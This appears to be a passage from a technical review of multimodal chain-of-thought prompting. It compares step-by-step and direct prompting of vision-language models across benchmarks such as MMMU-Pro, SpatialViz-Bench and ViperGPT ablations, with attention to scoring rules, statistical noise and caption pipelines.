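The answers appear to be correct, and PaLM-E produced each one in a single call, with the answer at the end of the steps. For the street sign, the steps are mostly transcription, as with KOSMOS-1, followed by a small inference from a rule and its exception. For the pizzas, the model had to find the right price on the menu and multiply it. For the basketball questions, it had to recognize people or teams and then recall facts that are not in the picture.

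The lunch question is the weakest evidence that the model used its input images. The prompt gives the times of the photographs as 10:30 am, 12:45 pm and 3:45 pm, and only one of those is a usual time for lunch. A sandwich is also a safe guess. The example is interesting mainly because PaLM-E had trained only on single-image prompts and because it worked directly from the photographs, whereas Socratic Models had used a text log.

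Florence recommended such steps as a way "to get a sense of what the model is picking up on". A yes-or-no answer about the street sign conveys only one bit of information, but a reader can check the words "except bicycles" against the photograph. The steps are less reliable as an account of how the model reached its answer. After the name Paul Pierce, PaLM-E's output included statements that the model was not sure and was not a basketball fan, along with the phrase "just google it". PaLM-E had no search engine, so this part of the rationale was false even though the answer was right.

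Driess and colleagues report accuracy on standard image benchmarks, including 66.1% on OK-VQA, the best result at the time. They report no benchmark score with the trigger sentence, and they don't print direct answers to the five questions in the table. It's quite possible that PaLM-E would have got some of these questions right without the trigger sentence, since 2 × $9.99 is easy to multiply and the paper's overview figure shows the correct answer to 372 × 18 with no steps.

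In the version published later in 2023 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Driess and colleagues gave PaLM-E one question with both kinds of prompt, asking what was in one photograph but not in another. Asked directly, PaLM-E answered "sunglasses". When the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step and explain", it wrote that the first photograph had sunglasses on top of folded clothes and the second didn't, and gave the same answer. The steps made this answer easier to check but no more accurate.

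### Which model was first

Driess and colleagues wrote in the preprint that others had shown zero-shot chain of thought on multimodal data with task-specific programs, citing Socratic Models, but to their knowledge "not via an end-to-end model". The preprint doesn't cite KOSMOS-1, which is also an end-to-end model. KOSMOS-1 had come out only about a week earlier, so Driess and colleagues may well not have known about it.

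The ICML version moves the statement to an appendix and changes "task-specific programs" to "language-composed programs", but it keeps the claim about end-to-end models and still doesn't cite KOSMOS-1. In a Google blog post from March, Driess and colleagues claimed more broadly that the ability had "so far only been demonstrated in the language-only domain". This conflicts with the credit their own paper gives to Socratic Models.

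Whether KOSMOS-1 refutes the narrower claim depends on what counts as a chain of thought. Huang and colleagues used a general instruction and no worked examples, and their model wrote intermediate text before answering. If a description of the image is a reasoning step, KOSMOS-1 did this first and the claim for PaLM-E is wrong. If the steps have to go beyond description, the film-review experiment doesn't clearly qualify. Driess and colleagues take the term from Kojima's paper, where the instruction is to think. Huang and colleagues cite only the earlier work by Wei and colleagues. They list "multimodal chain-of-thought prompting" as a separate setting from zero-shot prompting, and they don't claim to be the first to do it.

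A strict definition would also exclude some of PaLM-E's evidence, because most of the steps about the street sign are transcribed from the image. The pizza example is the clearest case of steps that do more than describe.

KOSMOS-1 therefore has the better claim to the first measured gain from prompting an end-to-end model, without examples, to write about an image before answering. PaLM-E was more likely the first such model to be prompted with "Let's think step by step", and its steps included calculations and recalled facts. Multimodal-CoT, another model from February 2023, doesn't qualify as either first because its developers trained it to write rationales.

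### The limits of chosen examples

PaLM-E's answers show that the trigger sentence can make an end-to-end model write steps that fit an image, even though its training included few examples of this. Driess and colleagues took most of the photographs themselves, so the model is unlikely to have learned the answers from captions on the web. This doesn't apply to the two basketball pictures, one from Flickr and the other from the public domain.

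As with the video answers from Socratic Models, the examples can't show how often the prompt works. Florence's account credits individual colleagues with particular prompts, and the paper doesn't report how many they tried or how they chose which to print. The five good answers might be all they collected, or they might be the best of fifty, which would require a model to succeed only one time in ten.

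Nor can they show whether the steps help. Suppose a researcher puts N questions to a model twice, once with step-by-step prompting and once with direct answering. Let b be the number of questions it gets right only with steps, and c the number it gets right only without them. Questions with the same result both times cancel out, so the change in accuracy is:

gain = (b − c) / N

A printed success with steps counts towards b only if the model could not also answer the question directly. The model could answer the sunglasses question directly, so that example adds nothing to the gain. Questions count towards c when the steps led the model to a wrong answer, and a selection of successes leaves all of them out. If c were larger than b, the prompt would make the model worse on average, but the same five examples could still appear in the paper.

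KOSMOS-1 gave 5.8 more correct answers per 100 reviews when it wrote a description first, but this result covers only one task. That figure is a net gain, so writing the description may have made some right answers wrong while correcting a larger number.

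## Benchmark comparisons of step-by-step and direct prompts

To compare step-by-step and direct prompts, researchers give one model the same images and questions twice and change only the instruction. They can then identify the questions that the model answers correctly only with the direct prompt.

The step-by-step and direct conditions still differ in more than the reasoning. A step-by-step reply is longer and gives its answer at the end, and a program has to extract that answer before scoring it.

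### College-level questions in 2024

Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, compared step-by-step and direct prompts on 1,730 college-level questions with up to ten answer options each. They built the set from an older benchmark, MMMU, by removing questions that language models could answer without the image and adding more wrong options. Step-by-step prompting raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 42.7% to 55.0%. Most models improved, but LLaVA-OneVision-72B, an open model, improved very little, and VILA-1.5-40B got much worse.

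The effect also depended on the subject. GPT-4o gained 14.5 points in technology and engineering, 8.2 in science and only 1.6 in art and design. LLaVA-OneVision-72B gained 2.3 points in technology and engineering and lost 17.1 in art and design. Text-only questions show a similar split between calculation and other tasks. Yue and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning helps less when the answer depends on interpretation.

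The benchmark ranks each model by the higher of its two scores, so the ranking doesn't show these differences. A model that scored lower with the step-by-step prompt is listed with its direct score, alongside others listed with their step-by-step scores.

Yue and colleagues also tried a prompt much like the one that had helped KOSMOS-1, using a second version of the benchmark in which the question appears only inside a screenshot or photograph. The prompt told models to write out the text before solving the problem. Scores for nine of 13 models changed by less than one point, and the largest gain was 3.2 points. Most of these models could evidently use the text in an image without copying it out first.

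### Format, wording and chance

Yue and colleagues suspect that VILA's score fell because the model had trouble following the instruction and keeping to the required answer format, so the drop may have little to do with reasoning. The scoring program counts a reply as wrong if it can't find an answer, even if the steps led to the right option.

Fan, Li and Zhuang (2026), in *Chains That See, Answers That Don't*, tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on multiple-choice questions about videos from the Video-MME benchmark. Their step-by-step prompt asked for at least five numbered steps, each citing a frame of the video, followed by a line with the answer. They scored the replies by two rules. The strict rule accepts a letter only in a recognizable position, such as after "Answer:" or at the very end. If there is no such letter, the lenient rule takes the last standalone A, B, C or D anywhere in the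 reply, so it may record D when a model writes that none of the options A, B, C or D fits the video.

With direct answering, the 32B model scored 61.7% and the 7B model 59.1%. The change with step-by-step prompting, in percentage points, depended on the scoring:

| Scoring | 32B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule, all questions | −5.3 | −7.3 |
| Lenient rule, all questions | −2.3 | −5.8 |
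| Strict rule, only questions with a readable answer in every condition | +3.1 | −5.5 |

The result for the 32B model changes sign depending on the scoring rule. Leaving out unreadable replies can also bias the comparison, since a model may be more likely to break the format on questions that are hard for it. The 7B model's loss is the more reliable finding because it appears under every rule. After correction for multiple tests, however, it is statistically significant only under the strict rule, which Fan and colleagues made their main one after seeing the data.

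The wording of both prompts matters too. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested 61 wordings on ten models and found that accuracy shifted by up to 15%. Its simplest prompt, "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly", is a typical baseline for direct answering. On a four-option version of MMMU-Pro, GPT-4o scored 53.5% with this prompt and averaged 57.8% across all the wordings, after the best and worst tenth were removed. GPT-4o can therefore seem to gain from almost any other instruction when this prompt is the baseline, whether or not the instruction mentions reasoning. InternVL2.5-8B, an open model, did better with the simple prompt, scoring 49.5% against an average of 47.8%.

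Ismithdeen and colleagues conclude that step-by-step wording helps proprietary models and not open ones. But one of their prompts tells the model to think step by step and then to "Respond only with" the letter of the best choice. A model that follows this prompt writes no steps, so a poor score with it isn't evidence against written steps.

Even with good prompts and perfect scoring, a small difference may be luck. If steps make no real difference, b (the questions a model gets right only with steps) and c should be about equal, and the standard error of the gain over N questions is roughly:

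SE = √(b + c) / N

Suppose a model answers 200 questions under both prompts, and exactly one of its two answers is right on 40 of them. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is √40 / 200, or about 3.2 percentage points, so a gain or loss of up to six points would not be surprising. Ismithdeen and colleagues ran open models three times on a benchmark of 1,500 questions and found a standard deviation of less than 0.3 points. That measures only variation between runs on the same questions, and a different sample of questions could easily move the score by more.

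### Twelve tasks and fourteen models

In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison. They tested 14 ordinary vision-language models, from the small Gemma-3-4B to GPT-4.1, on six tasks they classed as perception and six they classed as reasoning. They compared a direct prompt to generate the answer directly with a step-by-step prompt to think first "as an internal monologue" and then give a final answer. For some tasks, the step-by-step prompt also included "Let's think step by step."

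They found clear average changes on six of the tasks:

| Task | Class | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems with diagrams | Reasoning | +6.1 |
| Questions about several images | Reasoning | +4.9 |
| College-level science questions | Reasoning | +2.9 |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | Perception | −3.3 |
| Locating an object from a description | Perception | −4.6 |
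| Counting objects | Perception | −4.8 |

Almost every model did better with step-by-step prompts in mathematics, science and questions about several images. On logic puzzles and algorithmic puzzles (such as finding the fewest moves that solve a board), larger models tended to improve, while smaller ones improved little or got worse. An average over all 14 models would therefore depend on how many small models the researchers included.

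One mathematics problem shows four angles that together make a straight line, labelled x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2, and asks for x. Solving it takes only arithmetic once the labels are read. Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose 168 when asked directly. When prompted to reason step by step, it added the fractions, wrote 15x/12 = 180 and correctly found x = 144.

In one counting example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was given an image containing nine objects. It listed a purple bicycle, a yellow car, a blue scooter and four more cars, and answered seven. It counted its list correctly, but the list was missing two objects. An instruction to reason carefully doesn't help if the model works from an incomplete list.

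Step-by-step prompting can also lead a large model away from the right answer on a reasoning task. One logic puzzle shows a hexagon with the numbers 6, 4, 7, 1, 9 and a question mark. When asked directly, GPT-4o correctly answered 3 (the pairs 6 and 4, 1 and 9, and 7 and 3 each add up to 10). When prompted to work step by step, it tried several sums and averages, arrived at 6, which wasn't among the options, and then chose 8 without giving a real reason.

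Jin and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning steps are unnecessary or distracting in perception tasks. They observed that models answering questions about several images tend to describe each image and then reason from the descriptions. An end-to-end model that does this works much like a caption pipeline, though it can still use the images.

The scores are less precise than their decimal places make them look. Most tasks had 200 questions, and each model answered each question once per prompt at a temperature of 0.7, which means it chose among likely next tokens partly at random. Averaging over 14 models removes much of this randomness, but not the effect of which questions were chosen, because all the models answered the same ones.

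Some of the 4.6-point loss on locating objects could also come from formatting errors rather than failures to locate the object. Both prompts for this task ask for the letter of an option, although the questions have no options, and then for coordinates in JSON. The model has to ignore the request for a letter, and it may do this less reliably after several sentences of reasoning.

Jin and colleagues also tested eight reasoning-trained models and compared several of them with their backbones. Five open models gained little on average over the 12 tasks, which Jin and colleagues think is because their training concentrated too heavily on mathematics. Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking scored substantially higher than its backbone across the reasoning tasks, with a 24.7-point gain on algorithmic puzzles. This comparison changes the model as well as the length of its reasoning, so it can't isolate the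 effect of reasoning step by step.

### Which steps go wrong

Jin and colleagues investigated why step-by-step prompts help so much less with pictures of puzzles than with pictures of equations. They had o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, divide mathematics and logic problems into sub-questions that correspond to intermediate steps of a solution. Visual sub-questions require the image, for example to identify a pattern or decide whether two shapes are similar. Textual sub-questions, such as solving an equation, require only calculation or inference from facts already stated in words.

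Models scored about 20 points lower on visual sub-questions than on textual ones. Scores on visual sub-questions also correlated more strongly with scores on the original problems. These results suggest that the visual part of the reasoning limits the models' performance. But the two sets of sub-questions may have differed in difficulty for other reasons, and a correlation across models doesn't prove that better vision would raise the scores.

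In a manual check of 400 sub-questions, 93.0% of those for mathematics and 88.5% of those for logic were correct. GPT-4.1 filtered the sub-questions, and its instructions, as printed, require that a textual sub-question can't be answered without the image, when it should be answerable from the text alone. If GPT-4.1 followed them, some textual sub-questions needed the image, and the true gap is probably larger than 20 points.

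Jin and colleagues also sorted the errors in step-by-step answers by cause. In logic puzzles, more than 80% were errors of visual reasoning, in which the model perceived the picture correctly but drew a wrong conclusion from it, so better perception alone would not fix most of them.

Jin and colleagues also measured how often models re-examine the image or their own reasoning, the experiment the paper's title refers to. They cut each rationale into ten parts of equal length and had GPT-4.1 mark whether each part reconsidered the image ("Let me double-check the image") or the reasoning ("my earlier assumption might be wrong"). Models reconsidered their reasoning more often up to about the middle of the rationale and less often after that, while they reconsidered the image steadily less from the start. Reasoning-trained models such as QVQ-72B-Preview did both more often than ordinary models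 such as Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

The decline partly depends on how visual reflection is defined. The instructions given to GPT-4.1 count active description of the image as visual reflection, with "There seems to be a red circle next to the box" as an example. A model that describes a picture once and then solves the problem would therefore show a decline, even if it never rechecked that description. This approach may work well for an equation in a diagram, but less well for a puzzle in which every step depends on the picture.

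When Jin and colleagues covered essential parts of the images with a mosaic, the models' responses more often included doubts about both the image and the reasoning. Yet the models still frequently answered instead of saying that information was missing, so a phrase like "let me check the image again" doesn't mean that a model will change its response if the image is inadequate.

Jin and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. In Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking and three other reasoning-trained models, the weight on visual tokens fell as the rationale grew. Some of this decline is inevitable, because the weights add up to 1 and some of that total can go to each new token.

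### Videos

In their video experiment, Fan and colleagues tested whether the steps depended on the video by replacing each video with a different one from the same type of task and asking the question again. The new steps shared few content words with the old ones. The overlap was 0.14 for the 32B model and 0.12 for the 7B model, where 1 means identical vocabulary. Under the lenient rule, the final letter changed in 67% of cases for the 32B model and 60% for the 7B model. In one question about two people in Spider-Man costumes, the 32B model correctly described them drinking tea. When the video was replaced with one of a baseball match, the model wrote that none of the options applied.

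So these models use the video when they write steps, but the steps don't make them more accurate. Fan and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for the answer first and then five steps. The 32B model scored about two points higher than with direct answering, and the 7B model scored 0.8 or 3.8 points lower, depending on the scoring rule. Asking for the same number of steps after the answer hurt accuracy less, so most of the loss seems to come from the model relying on steps it wrote before answering. However, their prompt is far more demanding than "Let's think step by step", and a less demanding one might reduce accuracy less.

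Two other comparisons found similar results. *When Thinking Drifts* (2025) reports that telling Qwen2.5-VL and the reasoning-trained Video-R1 to think before answering lowered their accuracy on multiple video benchmarks. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) compares three reasoning-trained video models with and without step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning gave consistent gains mainly on Video-MMMU, which has expert-level questions about educational videos. When a question only asked the models to recognize an object or action, they often described the video at length or went through the options one by one, then gave the same answer they would have given without the steps.

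### Spatial puzzles

*SpatialViz-Bench* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can imagine changes to a picture. Its 1,180 puzzles involve working out, for example, how a cube looks after a rotation, where the holes are in a sheet of paper after it is unfolded, or which way a gear will turn. A program generated nearly all of the puzzles, so they are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. People with technical backgrounds scored 82.5% on a subset, and guessing would score about 25%.

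Such puzzles need several steps of inference, so on the usual view step-by-step prompting should help. For most models it didn't:

| Model | Direct answering | Step-by-step prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | 32.4% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | 29.6% | 21.4% |
| InternVL3-38B | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen-VL-max | 36.1% | 32.0% |
| Doubao-1.5-vision-pro | 37.5% | 33.3% |
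| GPT-4o | 30.8% | 31.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.9% | 32.5% |

Of the 14 open models tested on the puzzles with both prompts, 12 scored lower with the step-by-step prompt, one scored higher and one scored the same. Qwen-VL-max and Doubao-1.5-vision-pro, both proprietary, had the two highest scores with the direct prompt, and each scored about four points lower with the step-by-step prompt. These results support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step prompts hurt open models, but not their conclusion that such prompts help strong proprietary ones.

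Format failures don't explain why step-by-step prompts lowered some models' scores. When Wang and colleagues changed the rule for extracting answers, the drops for three open models changed by at most 1.2 points. The wording of the prompt matters more, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 28.3% with a second step-by-step prompt, which reduced its gain over direct prompting from 5.7 points to 1.5.

Most scores are so close to guessing that they have little room to fall, and few of the individual losses are large enough to rule out chance. The number of models that lost accuracy is better evidence, although the models were tested on the same puzzles and some come from the same developer. The open models lost most on purely visual tasks such as rotating objects in three dimensions. Wang and colleagues propose that writing an explanation interferes with a model's visual judgement. One way this could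 happen is through false spatial relations in the explanation, which Zhang found in rationales.

Results on other spatial tasks are mixed. In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) found that step-by-step prompts lowered average accuracy over 13 benchmarks in a wide range of models. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) compared a step-by-step prompt with the original direct prompts of five spatial benchmarks and found no consistent trend. On two of the benchmarks, open models did better with the original prompt, probably because its format suited the benchmark's rules for matching answers.

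### Exceptions to "helps reasoning, hurts perception"

Jin and colleagues' averages for diagrams with equations and for counting suggest that steps help reasoning and hurt perception. The spatial puzzles are an exception, since they don't gain from steps even though they require more inference than most of the tasks that do. Charts are another awkward case. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that steps lowered accuracy on the chart questions in ChartQA from 83.4% to 79.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 86.3% to 82.3% for InternVL3.5-4B. Both models already answered most of these questions correctly without steps, and the main difficulty is often reading the right value rather than calculating with it.

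There are exceptions in the other direction. *Dissecting Embodied Abilities in Multimodal Language Models through Skill-level Evaluation and Diagnosis* (2025) tested skills that a robot would need. In proprietary models, step-by-step prompts improved accuracy at drawing a box around an object but reduced it at pointing to a location. Both tasks ordinarily count as perception, so the rule can't explain the difference.

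*MM-CoT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can choose the one chain of three events that fits an image. Some of the wrong chains mention things that aren't in the picture, and others get cause and effect wrong, so the task combines perception and reasoning. Step-by-step prompting raised the score of Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 46.2% to 61.6% and that of GLM-4.5V from 61.0% to 70.5%. These are among the largest gains in any of the comparisons, perhaps because the model can check each candidate chain against the image in turn. However, the size of the gain for Qwen2.5-VL-72B is uncertain, because the benchmark's main results give it 58.0% on what appears to be the same task. From that baseline, the gain would be less than four points.

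Part of the problem is that the labels "perception" and "reasoning" do not always match the main difficulty of a question. Jin and colleagues class questions that need outside knowledge as perception, but the main difficulty is recalling a fact. Kojima and colleagues had found a loss of similar size on CommonsenseQA, which has no images, so the 3.3-point loss may be unrelated to vision. Jin and colleagues class questions about several images as reasoning, but one of their examples requires finding which of three maps shows overlapping regions like those on a fourth, which is largely a visual comparison.

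More of the cases fit the rule that steps help when a question takes several operations and the model can correctly state each result in words. Equations in diagrams meet both conditions, while reading a single value from a chart takes only one operation. Counting and mental rotation take several, but models make mistakes when they list the objects or describe the rotated cube, and then build on those mistakes. However, this rule was formed after the results were known, and it doesn't explain why boxes and points should differ.

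The effect of step-by-step prompts also depends on the model. They changed the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao-1.5-vision-pro in opposite directions on identical puzzles. Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?*, tested ten models released between 2023 and 2025 on questions about what people in photographs believe, feel or intend. Step-by-step prompts helped the older models considerably but barely helped the newer ones. The best of the newer models scored about 94%, which left little room to improve.

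Because the effect varies this much, an average over tasks depends mostly on which tasks are included. The six changes in the table of Jin and colleagues' results average +0.2 points, so a benchmark with equal numbers of questions from those tasks would show almost no effect. One with more diagram questions would show a gain, and one with more counting questions would show a loss. Their science figure may also combine different effects, because it comes from MMMU, which includes art and business as well. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-4o's gain was nine times as large in engineering as in art.

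In *SciVideoBench* (2025), a benchmark about scientific videos, step-by-step prompting lowered the overall score of most open models but clearly improved their accuracy on quantitative questions. Choosing a prompt by overall score alone would therefore rule out step-by-step prompting even for the calculations where it helps.

Even on a single task, the overall score can hide a large effect, because gains and losses on individual questions cancel out. If writing steps corrects 30 of 200 answers but makes 30 others wrong, the net gain is zero, while a system that wrote steps only where they helped would gain 15 points. The model introduced in *VideoAuto-R1* attempts this by answering first, then writing steps and a second answer only when its confidence in the first is low.

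## Controlled comparisons of separate tools and single models

Comparing tool pipelines with end-to-end models is harder than comparing prompts, because the two usually differ in their language model, vision model and training, as well as in how the image reaches the language model. If one scores higher, any of these differences could be the reason. The most useful experiments hold either the language model or the vision model fixed.

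### What a description can lose

The loss of information in a caption is an instance of a basic result in information theory, the data processing inequality: processing data can't add information about where the data came from. With q for the question, I for the image, c for the description and a for the answer:

MI(a; I | q) ≤ MI(c; I | q)

Mutual information (MI) is the number of bits one thing reveals about another. The answer can't reveal more about the image than the description does.

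In the two-mug example, if each mug is equally likely to be in front, a language model given only the caption "two mugs on a shelf" will guess right half the time. If a better captioner names the front mug correctly 90% of the time, the pipeline can't be right more than 90% of the time.

*RAVEN* (2026), a paper on a visual memory system for navigation, gives a more practical example. A captioner describes an image before the query is known, so it can reduce a picture of chicken thighs to "meat in a refrigerator". A later search of the captions for chicken thighs then fails.

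The limit is strict only if the description is the language model's only source of information about the image. *MIRL* (2026) applies the inequality "by analogy" to end-to-end models that describe an image first and then reason from the description. Such a model can still access the visual tokens, so it could recover a detail that its description left out.

None of this proves that end-to-end models are better. Choosing among four options takes at most two bits of information, which a short paragraph can easily contain. The same inequality also applies to visual tokens, because the vision encoder discards information when it produces them. Most importantly, the inequality limits only what information is available, and a model may fail to use information it has. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026), not to be confused with the similarly titled paper on pictures of mathematics problems, names two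 kinds of error. In a perceptual failure, the evidence the model extracts from the image lacks what the decision requires, while in a process failure the evidence is there but the answer doesn't follow from it. A poor caption causes perceptual failures, but a stronger language model may prevent process failures. Which effect is larger has to be determined by experiment.

### ViperGPT and the model inside it

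ViperGPT scored higher than BLIP-2, an end-to-end model that its programs can call. *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun, 2023) investigated where the improvement came from. Surís and colleagues, who developed ViperGPT, had chosen a different set of functions for each benchmark. Khandelwal and colleagues instead gave Codex, which writes the programs, all the image functions every time, as one would if the kind of question were unknown.

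With a wider choice of functions, ViperGPT went from an average of 8.7 points ahead of BLIP-2 to 0.8 points behind, by the benchmarks' own scoring. Its lead on GQA shrank from 6.2 points to 2.1, and on OK-VQA a lead of 11.1 points became a deficit of 3.6. Khandelwal and colleagues measured these differences against their own run of BLIP-2, which scored lower than the published one. Against BLIP-2's published scores, the original leads were 3.4 points on GQA and 6.0 on OK-VQA. The prompts that Surís and colleagues had written for each task were also unavailable, so part of the drop may come from losing those prompts and not from the wider choice of functions. In either case, the lead depended on work done specifically for each benchmark.

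Khandelwal and colleagues then removed BLIP-2 from ViperGPT, and in another version removed everything else. They also built a system that splits questions in words instead of code. In this system, which they call Successive Prompting, InstructGPT asks a simpler question about the image, BLIP-2 answers it, and InstructGPT uses the answer to write the next question, until it is ready to answer the original one. The results, in percent, were:

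| Benchmark | BLIP-2 alone | ViperGPT, all functions | ViperGPT without BLIP-2 | ViperGPT with only BLIP-2 | Successive Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2: basic questions about photographs | 64.8 | 63.9 | 55.0 | 64.4 | 57.8 |
| GQA: questions in several steps | 51.1 | 52.6 | 46.9 | 47.8 | 47.7 |
| OK-VQA: outside knowledge | 59.5 | 57.1 | 49.6 | 53.8 | 45.1 |
| A-OKVQA: common sense and knowledge | 63.5 | 61.7 | 44.9 | 57.8 | 55.2 |
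| A-OKVQA, multiple choice | 26.2 | 52.9 | 43.1 | 58.9 | 63.0 |
| ScienceQA: school science, multiple choice | 37.0 | 36.0 | 33.2 | 47.7 | 64.6 |

For the first four rows, InstructGPT judged whether each answer was acceptable, because the usual scoring can reject "riding a horse" when the expected answer is "horseback riding". In a manual check of cases where the two methods disagreed, InstructGPT was right 93% of the time.

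ViperGPT clearly outperforms BLIP-2 only on multiple-choice A-OKVQA, and its use of programs probably explains little of that advantage. The experiment took the option to which BLIP-2 gave the highest probability, but used InstructGPT to match ViperGPT's free-form answer to the closest option. BLIP-2 scored 63.5% on A-OKVQA with free-form answers and only 26.2% on multiple choice, so it might have done much better if InstructGPT had matched its answers to the options too.

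Without BLIP-2, ViperGPT kept an average of 84% of its free-answer score, and Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that having many modules makes it robust. But that figure depends heavily on using InstructGPT to judge the answers. By the benchmark's own scoring, removing BLIP-2 cut the OK-VQA score from 37.2% to 7.7%, and the manual check of InstructGPT's judgements didn't include the version without BLIP-2. With BLIP-2 as its only module, ViperGPT kept 95% of its free-answer score and did better than the full system on multiple choice. However, many of its programs simply passed the question to BLIP-2 in one step, so this version often amounted to using BLIP-2 alone.

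The comparison of code with words is more informative, because both systems used BLIP-2 for vision and received worked examples from the same datasets. Code did better on VQAv2 and OK-VQA and about equally well on GQA, while words did better on both multiple-choice tests, by 4 points on A-OKVQA and 17 on ScienceQA. ScienceQA requires background knowledge and several steps of inference, which InstructGPT can supply in a sentence but a program can only get by calling a function. Programs also failed more often on unfamiliar kinds of question. With all functions available, 21% of ViperGPT's programs for ScienceQA crashed or couldn't be parsed, compared with 1 or 2% on VQAv2, GQA and OK-VQA. Khandelwal and colleagues looked for types of question that suit code or words and found no clear pattern.

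Successive Prompting resembles a chain of thought in which a vision model supplies some steps. It used three worked examples per dataset, so it isn't zero-shot.

### An image or an exact description

ViperGPT contains several models that BLIP-2 doesn't, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of putting an image into words. Nagar, Jaiswal and Tan came closer to isolating it in *Zero-Shot Visual Reasoning by Vision-Language Models* (2024). They gave the language model Flan-T5 a text description of a scene, and gave a picture of the scene to BLIP-2, which feeds image vectors to the same Flan-T5. They also compared GPT-4 with its image-reading version, GPT-4V.

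The scenes came from two computer-generated datasets, CLEVR (simple geometric objects) and PTR (furniture and other objects made of parts), so an exact record of each scene exists. One CLEVR scene has a large brown rubber cylinder, a large gray rubber cube, a small green rubber cylinder, a large purple metal sphere and a small gray metal cube. The record lists these properties, each object's coordinates, and which objects are to its left, to its right, in front of it and behind it. One question is whether anything else has the same shape as the big metallic object. Flan-T5, which gets the record, has to find the purple sphere and check that no other entry is a sphere, while BLIP-2, which gets the picture, also has to recognize the five shapes and tell metal from rubber.

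Models given a text description of the scene scored higher than models given the image. Flan-T5 scored about 6 to 7 points higher than BLIP-2 on CLEVR and 17 to 18 points higher on PTR, where the objects are harder to recognize. GPT-4 scored about 17 points higher than GPT-4V on CLEVR. Without any information about the scene, accuracy was close to chance on both datasets, so the models weren't recalling answers from their training data.

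The gap was largest for questions that the record answers almost directly, such as whether an object exists or what colour it is. Counting on CLEVR was an exception. Although the record lists every object, BLIP-2 counted better from the picture than Flan-T5 did from the record, and GPT-4V did about as well as GPT-4.

In a third condition, Nagar and colleagues supplied both the picture and the record. BLIP-2 then did about as well as Flan-T5 did with the record alone, and GPT-4V did about 2 points better than GPT-4. The models did worse with the picture alone because the language model couldn't get from the visual tokens what the record stated outright.

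Nagar and colleagues attribute BLIP-2's loss of accuracy to its architecture, in which the vision component extracts information once and the language model can't obtain more. The experiment can't separate this cause from ordinary mistakes in perception. An exact record of the scene is equivalent to the output of a vision model that never makes an error, which no real pipeline has. The record also can't omit a relevant detail, because the datasets' questions are generated from the same scene information. The results therefore show how much accuracy BLIP-2 loses between the picture and the language model, but not that a captioner would lose less.

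The same caution applies to a test using real photographs from GQA, where Flan-T5 scored 78.7% when given text and BLIP-2 scored 56.8% when given images. The text presumably came from GQA's annotations, which are also the source of its questions.

Nagar and colleagues also tested "Let's think step by step" with the text records. It marginally improved GPT-3.5-Turbo, the largest model they tried it on, and made both sizes of Flan-T5 worse. Even with the prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored lower than the larger Flan-T5 did when answering directly. They didn't try the prompt on GPT-4 because of the cost.

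GPT-3.5-Turbo improved most clearly at counting on CLEVR and arithmetic on PTR, but got worse at visual analogies. Jin and colleagues, however, found that step-by-step prompts made models count objects in images less accurately. The two experiments used different models, but together their results fit the idea that counting step by step helps when the list of objects is correct and hurts when the model has to make the list itself.

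As of 2026, models still do better with exact text than with images. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) took 1,516 questions from MMLU, a text benchmark covering 57 subjects, and replaced words such as "cards" and "aces" with pictures of the things they name. All 42 models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6, did worse with the pictures. The loss ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini-3-Flash to 47.4 for the older InternVL2-8B. It averaged 10.1 points for reasoning-trained models and 25.5 for the others.

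The pictures lower accuracy mainly because models have to recognize what is in them. When Hua and colleagues kept the words and added blank white images, accuracy changed by no more than one point. Pictures of the written words also reduced accuracy much less than pictures of the things themselves. Some of the loss reflects ambiguity, since two people asked to identify the intended concepts from the pictures were right only about 90% of the time. The selection of questions also favours text, because Hua and colleagues kept only those that Gemini-2.0-Flash answered correctly both from the original wording and when captions replaced the pictures.

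Step-by-step prompting improved accuracy with both words and pictures but didn't reliably close the gap between them, which grew by about 3 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and shrank by about as much for the 8B version. Training closed the gap in *Reading, Not Thinking*, where a model was trained on its own reasoning about ordinary text, paired with images of that text. The model became at least as accurate with the images as with the text, so a language model that takes visual tokens doesn't have to have this gap.

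### Captions that a model has to write

A fair test of pipelines needs descriptions that contain the errors and omissions of a real vision model. Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *MMMU*, the college-level benchmark on which MMMU-Pro is based, gave text-only models either captions from LLaVA-1.5, an end-to-end model, or the text that a recognition program found in the image. For each language model they also tested an end-to-end model based on it:

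| Language model | Question only | With recognized text | With caption | End-to-end model with the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 31.2% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 34.0% (BLIP-2) |
| Vicuna-13B | 31.0% | 31.9% | 32.7% | 33.6% (LLaVA-1.5-13B) |
| GPT-4 | 33.8% | not tested | not tested | 55.7% (GPT-4V) |

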